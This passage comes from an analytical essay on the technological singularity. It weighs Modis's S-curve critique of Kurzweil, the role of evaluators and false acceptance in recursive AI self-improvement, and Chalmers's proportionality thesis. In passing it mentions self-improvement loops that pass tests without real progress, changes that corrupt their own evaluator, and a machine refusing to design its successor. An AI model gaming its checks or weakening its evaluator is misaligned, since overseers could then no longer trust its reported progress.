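The milestones of the exponential forecast have since failed to appear, as Modis pointed out in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* some twenty years after the original article. His own forecast has not done well either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone that has already happened, comparable to the Internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. AI therefore came later than the exponential curve predicted and earlier than his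 S-curve did. The charts can't establish either view, because they have so few points and the forecaster decides what counts as one.

### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Modis has a more general objection, which is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. He models growth with the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. The speed of growth depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows slowly at first because there are few rabbits, and slowly at the end because the grass is running out. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

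Kurzweil accepted that growth within a single paradigm levels off, and used rabbits in a new habitat as an example. He replied that a new S-curve replaces each old one, so computing as a whole can continue to grow exponentially. He considered the resources behind this growth practically unlimited. These resources include the accumulated stock of methods and the variety of ideas and market conditions from which people draw new options. He thought the physical capacity of matter and energy to support computation would eventually become a limit, within a couple of centuries.

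Modis answered that a series of S-curves can add up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together followed a logistic curve. This counters Kurzweil's claim that replacement can go on indefinitely, but it does not show how high the larger curve goes. If computing levels off in two hundred years, both men can be right about S-curves and the Singularity can still happen in 2045, as Kurzweil predicts.

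Modis therefore tried to estimate the ceiling. He calculated that an exponential runs 15% above the matching S-curve once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and thought most people could tell the two curves apart by then. He also looked at American oil production, Moore's law and world population, and judged that each had reached between 7% and 13% of its ceiling when its growth began to seem explosive. If today's technology is at such a point, as Kurzweil said, it can grow at most fourteenfold. In 2006 Modis had used a looser version of this argument to predict that computing power would never exceed about 10²⁵ operations per second, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

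This estimate is much weaker than the objection it supports. It relies on locating a knee in the curve, and Modis had shown that the knee's position depends on the observer. For Moore's law, he had to assume a ceiling before he could say how close the trend was to it. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling, as his own figures for world population show. The twentieth-century data gave a ceiling of about 9 billion people, while the data since the time of Christ gave 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

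His record as a forecaster is mixed, and it shows that a forecaster can call the top of an S-curve too early, just as one can extend an exponential too far. Using a curve fitted to data up to 1988, he correctly predicted that American deaths from AIDS would level off in the 1990s at a little over 2% of all deaths. But in 2005 he concluded that the rush to the Internet was over for the time being, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would probably reach only 33% within ten years. He did allow for another wave of growth later, and most of the world's people are now online.

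Modis made a better point about the data, observing that Kurzweil found double exponentials only when he divided performance by price, a ratio that combines two separate trends. The number of transistors on a chip shows no such acceleration. Moore first described that number in 1965 as doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to two years.

Modis also criticised Kurzweil for judging his fits by their correlation. A correlation close to 1 shows only that the points lie near some straight line, and it can be just as high for a curve that describes them badly. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to American economic output, which Kurzweil had called exponential. The S-curve did about three times better on a stricter measure of error.

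### From cheap computing to intelligence

Even if the computing trend continued, it would only show how many calculations people can buy, while the Singularity is a claim about intelligence. In the words of IEEE Spectrum, neuroscientists and AI researchers complained that "no one today has more than the faintest idea" of how to reverse engineer the brain. According to the magazine, Kurzweil assumed that Moore's law would remove the obstacles.

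This is not quite fair to Kurzweil, whose 2001 essay says that computing power on the scale of the brain is necessary but not sufficient, and that the software matters even more. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a reissue of three older essays, gives two reasons why people would find the software in time. The first is that brain scanning was improving exponentially too. The second is that the brain's design had to be fairly simple, because the human genome contains only about 800 million bytes, or 23 million after compression. He thought engineers could manage a program of that size.

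Kurzweil's argument from the genome proves less than he wanted. A genome is a set of instructions for growing a brain, and it works only inside a developing body, which supplies much that the instructions leave out. Kurzweil acknowledged part of this when he wrote that the wiring involves a lot of randomness and that a baby's brain organises itself through contact with a complicated world. A short genome shows that short instructions can be enough when cells and experience supply the rest, but it does not show how to write the equivalent instructions for a computer.

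Developers built today's AI by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, not by copying scanned brains. Kurzweil came closer to this in the 2001 essay, where he predicted that computers would read with understanding by the second decade of the century and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. He was wrong about the main way the software would be developed, but his assumption that cheap computing would help people find a way has held up better than his critics expected.

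Kurzweil's account still doesn't establish how much intelligence a given increase in computing would produce. A billion times more computing does not obviously make a mind "a billion times more intelligent", and it isn't clear what that would mean. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, Vinge's logarithmic rule for software, exponential growth in computing gives only linear growth in effectiveness, while double exponential growth gives exponential growth. Machines would then improve at an accelerating pace only if Kurzweil's line curves upwards rather than running straight, so Modis's complaint about dividing by price matters to the argument.

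Modis doubts that faster thinking is so valuable, noting that the most intelligent people are not generally the richest, most creative or most powerful. He also expects people to stop wanting faster computers, as they stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. The comparison is poor because people keep finding new uses for faster computers, whereas a calculator has only one.

### Whether a past regularity is a law

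Critics also object to the word "law". *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as treating an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. According to *Googling the Future*, he mistakes developments that may be temporary and local for a metaphysical principle. For centuries before 1960, for example, the world's population grew along a curve that would have reached infinity in 2026. From the early 1970s it fell further and further below that curve as birth rates dropped, and nobody could have predicted this from the curve alone.

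Kurzweil replied that his models are valid "for theoretical reasons" and also match the data. His mechanism is that people use each generation of tools to make the next, and a trend with a known cause deserves more confidence than one without. But the mechanism explains only why the feedback is positive. The growth rate depends on c₁ and c₂, and both are constant in his model, so a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, c₂ falls as knowledge accumulates, and the same mechanism can produce a curve that flattens.

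There is also less historical evidence for replacement than the word "law" suggests. Computing has had five paradigms, so one has replaced another only four times. The trend may also be regular because people planned for it. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, who suggested that Moore's law was a set of industry expectations and goals. If so, it lasts as long as companies find it worthwhile to meet them.

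Kurzweil thinks people will always find it worthwhile to keep improving technology. In the essays reissued as *celebrating*, he argues that a company that stopped improving its products would go out of business, and that people will not give up cures for cancer out of fear of misuse. He compares ethical controversies to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. This is a reasonable explanation of why many firms keep trying to make progress, but it doesn't show that they will keep succeeding at the same rate.

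### What selects the improvements

Feedback of this kind also needs something to sort good changes from bad ones. Kurzweil addresses this most directly in his discussion of "order", by which he means information that fits a purpose. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds information but no order. A simpler scientific theory that explains more may contain less information but more order. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* describes evolution as drawing options from the surrounding disorder and continually pruning them, so that order increases.

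Kurzweil's account thus includes a way to propose changes, a way to choose among them and a way to keep the results. DNA keeps the results in living things, and written records keep them in technology. The evaluator, which chooses among changes, is survival in nature and mostly the market in technology, because customers abandon products that work badly or cost too much. Kurzweil says the purpose of a computer program that evolves strategies for investing in shares is to make money. He adds that the key to any such process is "defining the problem".

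For example, suppose the investment program tests its strategies on last year's prices and keeps the most profitable ones. Some of these will have profited from chance events that year and will lose money the next. Each of those is a false acceptance, because the test defines the problem as making money last year, which is not what the program's owner wanted.

Kurzweil's equations assume that computing adds to useful knowledge at a fixed rate, and they leave out the possibility that someone adopts a harmful design or discards a good one. This simplification was tolerable for twentieth-century computers because buyers could time a computer and read its price, so they would soon notice if a chip was slower than its maker claimed. The quality of a mind is much harder to measure.

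Market tests also take months or years. Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate further "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression", and his enhanced scientists change their own thought processes while doing a century's work in an hour. They would make many more changes before customers could test any one of them. They would need a faster way to evaluate each change, and Kurzweil does not say what it would be.

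## Whether the feedback needs reliable self-improvement

The lack of a fast evaluator weakens Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts only if the feedback depends on telling good changes from bad ones. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone checking the design, and engineers improve their machines every year despite frequent mistakes, so a feedback loop can tolerate some errors. How many it can tolerate depends on how much damage a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it.

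### Generating, evaluating and retaining changes

Repeated improvement requires generating possible changes, evaluating them, and retaining the good ones so that the next round starts from a better position. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, describes a round of AI self-improvement in which an improver looks at the current system and its history and proposes a successor. A selection rule then either installs the successor or keeps the old system. One AI could both propose and select changes, or an AI could propose them while a person selects.

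A loop fails at generation if nobody proposes a change that would help. Lu shows this with a program that repairs small logic circuits, each with eight yes-or-no inputs and seven gates. When the program could change only the four gates nearest the inputs, it could build 81 different functions. When it could change all seven, it could build 2,187. Learning from failed attempts cut the average number of checks it needed in the larger case from 1,094 to about 10. But learning never let it build a function that its permissions ruled out, even with a perfect evaluator that compared every candidate with the full list of correct outputs.

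If the evaluator accepts proposed changes at random, the loop keeps good and bad ones in the proportions in which they arrive, so the system gets worse if most are harmful. An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

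Failures to retain improvements are easy to overlook because the system can still look as if it is improving. A language model can often answer a hard question better by making many attempts and picking the most common answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of extra computation typically leaves no lasting change in the model. Other methods update the model's memory or parameters, and only these give later rounds something to build on.

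### How many mistakes a loop can afford

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI proposes 100 changes to itself, of which five help and 95 do harm. Each accepted change moves the system one step forward or one step back. The evaluator accepts 80% of the helpful changes, so the system gains four steps from them. Whether it improves overall depends on the false acceptance rate, which is the share of harmful changes that the evaluator accepts.

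| False acceptance rate | Steps gained | Steps lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9.5 | −5.5 |
| about 4.2% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2% | 4 | 1.9 | +2.1 |

If its evaluator rejected 90% of bad changes, this system would be better off making no changes at all. Bad proposals outnumber good ones by 19 to 1, so accepting even 10% of them does more harm than good. But the evaluator doesn't have to be nearly perfect. If it accepts 2% of bad changes, the system still improves, even though almost a third of the changes it accepts are harmful.

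The break-even rate comes from a simple formula. Let p be the share of proposals that help, a the share of helpful proposals that the evaluator accepts, and h the size of a typical harm divided by the size of a typical gain. The loop makes progress when the false acceptance rate is below

p × a / ((1 − p) × h)

With p = 0.05, a = 0.8 and h = 1, this gives 4.2%. If half the proposals helped, the limit would rise to 80%, and any evaluator that accepted good changes more often than bad ones would be enough for progress. If only one proposal in 100 helped, the limit would fall to about 0.8%. If a typical harm were ten times as large as a typical gain, with everything else as in the table, it would fall to about 0.4%.

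The reliability needed therefore varies between loops, because a better proposer can make up for a worse evaluator. By the same formula, the requirement may also become stricter over time. If people and machines find the easiest improvements first, as Hanson argued, a smaller share of later proposals will help, and an evaluator that was good enough at the start may no longer be.

One response is to reject more changes, which reduces mistakes but also slows progress. If a stricter evaluator accepts only 0.5% of the harmful changes but also only 20% of the helpful ones, the net progress is about half a step per round, compared with 2.1 steps for the evaluator with a 2% error rate.

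If the 95 bad changes are useless instead of harmful, the system gains 4 steps whatever the false acceptance rate is. Accepting all 100 proposals would be slightly better, since it would include the fifth helpful change. Accepting useless changes wastes effort, because someone has to write, install and maintain them, but it can't make the system worse, so the loop hardly needs an evaluator.

Useless changes can look like improvements because test scores vary by chance. Chen and her co-authors calculate what happens when a loop tests a starting system and 99 proposed changes, none of which makes any difference, and adopts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. The second system tested has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on down to 1 in 100, so the loop adopts about 4.2 changes on average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points,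 the recorded score will rise by about 5 points on average, but the system's real ability will stay the same and a fresh test would show no gain on average. The calculation assumes that the chance errors are independent, so real loops that reuse the same test questions may behave differently.

### The case that reliability is necessary

The illustration treats each harmful change as one step back, but some do more harm because later rounds inherit them. Suppose an accepted change damages the evaluator, raising its false acceptance rate from 2% to 6%. The next 100 proposals then bring 4 steps forward and 5.7 back, so the loop loses 1.7 steps per round instead of gaining 2.1. It also becomes more likely to accept further damage to its evaluator.

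For this reason, changes to the machinery of improvement need more careful checking than changes to a single tool. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about AI systems for scientific research. A script used in one experiment can spoil only that experiment, while a change to how the system selects problems, gathers evidence or judges success affects all its later work. The paper recommends testing such changes both separately and within the whole system, on tasks from outside the system. Even what looks like a clear improvement can backfire. For example, a stricter checker may suppress useful exploration.

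The idea that each machine in a chain might be worse than the one that built it is older than Good's argument. In work from the late 1940s onwards, von Neumann proposed that machines that build other machines have a critical size, below which each builds a simpler machine than itself and above which the process "can become explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that AI self-improvement may have a similar threshold. They also describe model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on data polluted by the output of earlier generations and can produce less variety. However, their evidence for a threshold is an analogy. Von Neumann connected his critical size with a machine's ability to copy itself, and they connect theirs with a system's ability to use a description of itself, neither of which is the same as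 a limit on the rate of false acceptance.

A longer process also gives an unreliable evaluator more chances to pass a bad change. If the evaluator has a 1 in 4 chance of passing a bad change each time, and the change is submitted three times independently, the probability that it passes at least once is 37/64, or about 58%. Lu contrasts this with following the majority of three independent checks, which lowers the error from 1 in 4 to 5/32, or about 16%. Three checks can therefore raise or lower the error, depending on how the loop uses them.

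Lu also shows that the chance of at least one false acceptance in a whole run is no greater than the sum of the chances at each decision. Keeping each decision's chance below 0.005% is therefore enough to keep the total below 5% over 1,000 decisions. An evaluator that passes bad changes up to a third of the time could reach this standard by following the majority result of repeated checks. Lu's formula calls for 179 independent checks per decision. Independence is difficult to achieve because an AI judge that mistakenly prefers long answers will probably do so on every check.

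Self-improvement is far harder if the system must avoid every error than if its improvements only have to offset its errors. The stricter standard makes sense if a single bad change can irreversibly ruin everything that follows, but the weaker one is better if most bad changes cause limited, repairable damage. Much of the disagreement about reliability is therefore about whether mistakes can be undone.

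Existing systems give some indirect evidence that evaluation matters. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. In a wider count of 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 were in fields where programs, simulations or the reproduction of a published result can check the work. Economics, clinical decision-making, law, history and philosophy had only one loop between them, although AI models do well on exam questions in those fields. One would expect this pattern if loops need an evaluator that is accurate and easy to run. But researchers also prefer problems on which they can easily measure and publish a gain, so the count doesn't prove that loops elsewhere would fail.

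### Structural and effective recursion

Even a loop that never accepts a bad change may not produce positive feedback, which requires changes that make the AI better at making further improvements. In the illustration, suppose the changes the AI keeps make it better only at translating poetry. Its next 100 proposals are no better than the last 100, so it gains the same 2.1 steps in every round, or 21 steps after ten rounds. If each round's gains instead raised the next round's by 10%, the total after ten rounds would be about 33 steps, and the gap would keep widening.

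Lu reports that *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), a survey by Duan and colleagues, distinguishes structural recursion from effective recursion. Recursion is structural when a revision made in one round controls how a later round works. It is effective when the revision also leads to better successors on a comparable budget, as judged by an independent evaluator. For example, an AI might rewrite the instructions it uses to choose its next experiment. If it follows the new instructions in the next round, the recursion is structural. It is effective only if the new instructions lead to better successors than the old ones would have.

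Other researchers have drawn almost the same distinction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that detects it has too little experience of objects slipping from its grip, changes how it gathers practice, and uses the new method in later training. The robot has revised how it improves, but the paper ranks this one level below a verified gain, which requires larger improvements from the same starting point with the same resources. The test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is whether a successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Reaching a fixed score more easily does not count, since the next improvement of the same size may be just as hard as before.

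A rising score can't show that recursion is effective, because the system and its improver change together. Chen and her colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B, because B is easier to improve. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears eight times as good, though the two are equally good. More data from the same run would not reveal this.

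They recommend a swap test, in which the researcher gives the old and new improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then compares the results. In a review of studies up to October 2026, they found 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of these included a swap test with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of them, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of the three, by Tan and colleagues, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system's score, while the original added 4.9.

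Effective recursion has therefore happened, at least on a small scale and by the researchers' own measurements. But a lead of 2.3 points after one update is far from an intelligence explosion. To show that improvers get better at an increasing rate, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which the difference grows from one test to the next.

Many of the other studies compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), for example, includes a run that holds constant the part of the system that modifies the rest. This comparison can show that letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. It doesn't isolate how much better the later improver is, because the two runs produce different systems for their improvers to work on.

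Some designers avoid the question by choosing a task that resembles self-improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own program, though not the language model inside it. They assume that an agent that scores better on coding tests will also be better at modifying itself, since that is also a coding task. This is plausible, but *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the designers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that a higher test score does not always mean greater potential for self-improvement. They instead rated each agent by how well its descendants performed.

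### The case that mistakes are tolerable

Evolution is the best example of improvement without a planner. Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, and no one inspects them beforehand. They are tested by whether the organism survives. A single outcome is a poor guide, since a well-adapted animal may die in a flood, but differences in survival add up over many lives and generations.

Evolution also limits the damage from a bad change, because a harmful mutation affects only the organism that carries it and that organism's descendants. The loop in the illustration has no such protection, because every accepted change goes into the only copy of the system. Evolution therefore shows that a loop can succeed with blind proposals and a noisy evaluator if it has a large population and plenty of time. It is weaker evidence that such a loop could drive an explosion lasting months or years,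 which may be too short for chance errors to average out.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same protection. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent goes into the archive even if it scores worse, as long as it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of software repair problems rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues tried a version with no archive, in which each agent built on the latest one, and it did worse. Some lower-scoring agents turned out to be ancestors of better ones.

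This result is good evidence that a loop doesn't have to reject every bad change immediately. But the agents could not alter the archive's rules, the tests, or how the system chose parents. An archive protects a loop much better from a broken agent than from a broken evaluator, because the loop uses the evaluator to decide which stored agents to build on.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version after finding a fault, works in a similar way. In the illustration, the evaluator with a 10% false acceptance rate let through 9.5 harmful changes and lost 5.5 steps overall. If later tests caught and reversed 58% of those changes, the loop would break even, and a higher share would produce a net gain. A poor evaluator can therefore be enough if a second check catches enough of the harmful changes it missed. A fault that neither test can detect will stay in the system, however many old versions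 are available.

People can also do the checking, and already do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can include people alongside AI agents and automated tests. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that today's systems rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic's developers have AI write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems but must check it line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

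Human checking doesn't show that the loop can work without a reliable judge, and it may limit how fast the loop runs. Suppose proposing and building a change takes nine days and checking it takes one, so the generation time (the time for one full cycle) is ten days. If an AI proposes and builds a hundred times faster, the generation time falls to just over one day, but it can't fall below one day unless people check faster. AI tools may help them do that, but then the result depends partly on how reliable those tools are.

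Vinge's account offers another way around the requirement, because his routes through networks, interfaces and biology don't need a program that edits itself. But they still need an evaluator if each improvement is to help produce the next. If an engineer designs a better brain-computer interface, someone has to find out whether it makes its users more capable, and whether those users are then better at designing the next one.

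### Weak and strong recursion

Writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, gave a different reason for separating the feedback from self-directed AI. He calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more and stronger iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. He calls recursion strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even people don't qualify, because each generation adds to the knowledge of the next but does not design better brains for its children.

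Ball argues that AI already shows weak recursion on a large and growing scale, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. When an AI speeds up research, people have usually specified its tasks, following goals that managers set. He still accepts that weak recursion could bring a faster rise in AI capabilities over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen.

Ball's distinction is about who directs the process, while that of Duan and colleagues is about whether it works, and the two can vary independently. Iron tools that help people make better iron tools are weakly recursive in Ball's sense, but the recursion is effective. An AI that designed its successor without help and produced a worse one would be strongly recursive but ineffective. Ball's "weak" and "strong" are also easy to confuse with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's older use of the words. As Zhang, Yuan and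 Zhang describe it, his "weak" self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, and his "strong" self-improvement improves the ability to improve. By that definition, people and machines working together could achieve the strong kind.

Ball uses his distinction to argue against banning the use of AI to make better AI, but he supports laws that keep people in control of the process. His employer would benefit if governments took that advice, so readers may want to treat his view of the risks with some caution. Whatever his employer's interest, his examples show that a technology can help to improve itself for centuries without being able to judge the improvements, as long as its users can.

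Iron and railways don't show that weak recursion produces an explosion. Both helped to make more of themselves, but neither led to a runaway, possibly because people still did most of the invention and testing. If so, the speed that Vinge and Kurzweil predicted might require a move towards strong recursion, in which machines take over the checking too. But the difference between weak and strong recursion is a matter of degree. An AI company could automate nine-tenths of its evaluation and leave the hardest tenth to people, and the pace would then depend on how often that tenth held up the rest.

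### The requirement that survives

The case for reliability shows that accumulated harm can reverse progress, and that the damage is worst when it reaches the evaluator. The case against it shows that a loop can survive many bad changes, and that the AI need not find them itself. Both are compatible with a modest requirement:

*Over the process as a whole, the gains that it keeps must outweigh the harm that it fails to undo, and enough of those gains must make further improvement easier or faster.*

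The process here includes all the people and machines that take part in it. It can accept more bad changes than good ones if the bad ones are small or someone later reverses them. It can even get worse for several rounds, as long as it can recover. It needs neither a proof that each change helps nor a program that rewrites its own code.

For an explosion, each round has to come sooner than the last or achieve more, so evaluation can't take up a growing share of the generation time. Evaluation also has to stay above break-even as the proposals become more complex and good ones perhaps become rarer. A company whose engineers can reliably compare this year's AI system with last year's meets the requirement for now, but it would no longer do so if its systems began to propose designs that neither the engineers nor their tests could judge.

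## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power to improve intelligence

Gains in intelligence make further gains come faster only if more intelligent systems are better at improving AI. Vinge took this for granted, and Kurzweil assumed something similar, that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Chalmers named the assumption the proportionality thesis and built the most careful version of the argument around it.

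### Chalmers's three premises

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI before long.
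2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise applies only if no defeater intervenes. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claims about dates are much weaker than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

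Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence that evolution produces intelligence easily. Even if it almost never does, anyone who wonders about the question must live where it did.

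Premise 2 depends on people creating AI by a method that they can easily extend. Programmers can improve almost any program, and a developer can refine a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Parents, by contrast, create human-level intelligence by having children, but they have no simple way to extend that method to produce geniuses. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small extension, enough to get past the human level.

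Premise 3 relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so it can build one at least 10% better than the best they could build, which gives 121. The next scores 133, and the forty-ninth machine passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score. In the series that never reaches 120, the thesis fails at the first machine, which scores 110 but can build only a machine that scores 115, about 4.5% better.

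Chalmers restricts the thesis to some class of systems that people can build, and to enough generations to reach superintelligence. If a hundredfold increase in intelligence is enough and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, that takes about 49 generations. He allows that the thesis could still fail, because intelligence might have a ceiling, each gain might be smaller than the last, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

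Chalmers's positive case for the thesis is a brief comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He points out that the difference in their design ability seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad accuses Chalmers of conflating design ability with intelligence. The charge fits this example, which starts from a difference in design ability and so can't show that intelligence produces one. Turing's computer was also much less intelligent than Turing. But Chalmers did list the possible gap between intelligence and design ability among the ways his thesis could fail. In 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper focused on the thesis, since he thought the argument might depend largely on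 it.

### The defeaters he allows

Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones and situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource such as energy, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely to prevent an explosion. People might stop the process, or a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as in the objection Good considered. When he discussed a ban at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating better successors could be enough to start the process, though other AI+ systems might stop it if they already existed.

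A condition like "absent defeaters" would make the argument trivial if it covered everything that could prevent an explosion. Chalmers therefore limits it to things that stop a system from using an ability it has, though he admits that this distinction is unclear for resources. For example, a machine might be able to work out how to train a better successor but have too few chips to do it. One could say either that the shortage prevents the machine from using its ability or that the machine lacks the ability. On the first description the argument still holds, but it no longer gives a reason to expect superintelligence in a world where chips are scarce.

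### The human level as a threshold

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) accepts that machines will become more intelligent than people, which he predicted would take 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow exponentially. One of his reasons is that human intelligence is only one range on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and Walsh sees no reason why growth should accelerate just past our level.

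Defenders of the Singularity answer that people are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, because people may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that could start the process. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a point-by-point response, defends the threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what an idealised general-purpose computer could. Human intelligence would then be special because it is universal in the same sense as the computer.

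This defence fails, because an ordinary laptop is also universal apart from its limited memory, and a laptop running a spreadsheet doesn't design better laptops. A better answer is that the argument doesn't need the human level to be special. Chalmers requires only that people can build a system better than themselves at designing systems, and he allows that a loop could even start from a machine below the human level. Walsh's objection gives no reason to think people can't build a system that is better at design than they are.

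Yampolskiy had earlier raised a related doubt, noting that programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, similarly argued that designing a superhuman system would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning could produce intelligence by routes different from the human one, without anyone understanding the mind beforehand. The success of neural networks since then supports his reply.

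### Speed and hard problems

Walsh adapts Vinge's example of the dog to argue that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that people need years of experience and training to become intelligent, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. Yampolskiy answers that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. He also mentions people who lack much of their brain tissue and still think almost normally. But he admits that this is speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurate simulation of a dog.

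The chess-playing dog matters less than the dispute suggests, since the systems in question would already be at least as capable as people. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project. It would be far more powerful than they were, whether or not we call it more intelligent. In an earlier paper that he quotes, Yampolskiy distinguishes performing better from becoming better at self-improvement. A system that buys more memory performs better, but to become better at improving itself, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

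A model by a researcher at the drug company Pfizer shows how much better choices can speed up research when the tests themselves take as long as before. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. An agent with intelligence β picks the most productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

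β + (1 − β)r

If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 has a 91% chance of choosing a productive one and an agent with β = 0.1 has a 19% chance, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times faster. If half are productive, it is only 1.7 times faster. As productive hypotheses become very rare, its advantage approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. Luuk's simulations gave advantages between 1.8 and 8.9. When each test took a hundred times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

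In this model, greater intelligence brings at most a proportionate gain, and usually a smaller one. This is a reason not to assume proportionality by default. But the cap follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, since an agent's chance of choosing well cannot exceed 100%. A real researcher might also think of new hypotheses or invent a quicker test. Each agent's intelligence stays fixed, so the model doesn't test self-improvement.

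Walsh also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. If a planner has to compare every combination of 40 yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 50 choices in the same time. Other problems can't be solved by any program, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

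Yampolskiy replies that a system can be superintelligent without solving such problems, and that there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Chalmers made a similar point in 2012 against the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. He argued that even if minds can never do more than ordinary computers in principle, that limit allows for everything from mice to Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top. Yampolskiy also suggests that new kinds of computing might avoid the limits. This is less convincing, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, however slowly, so a quantum computer can't solve a problem that no program can solve.

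Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI researchers usually use methods that find good answers without comparing every combination, though he adds that these methods have limits too. His objection would refute the proportionality thesis only if finding a better AI design were one of the problems that quickly become intractable, and he doesn't show that it is.

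### Environment, body and culture

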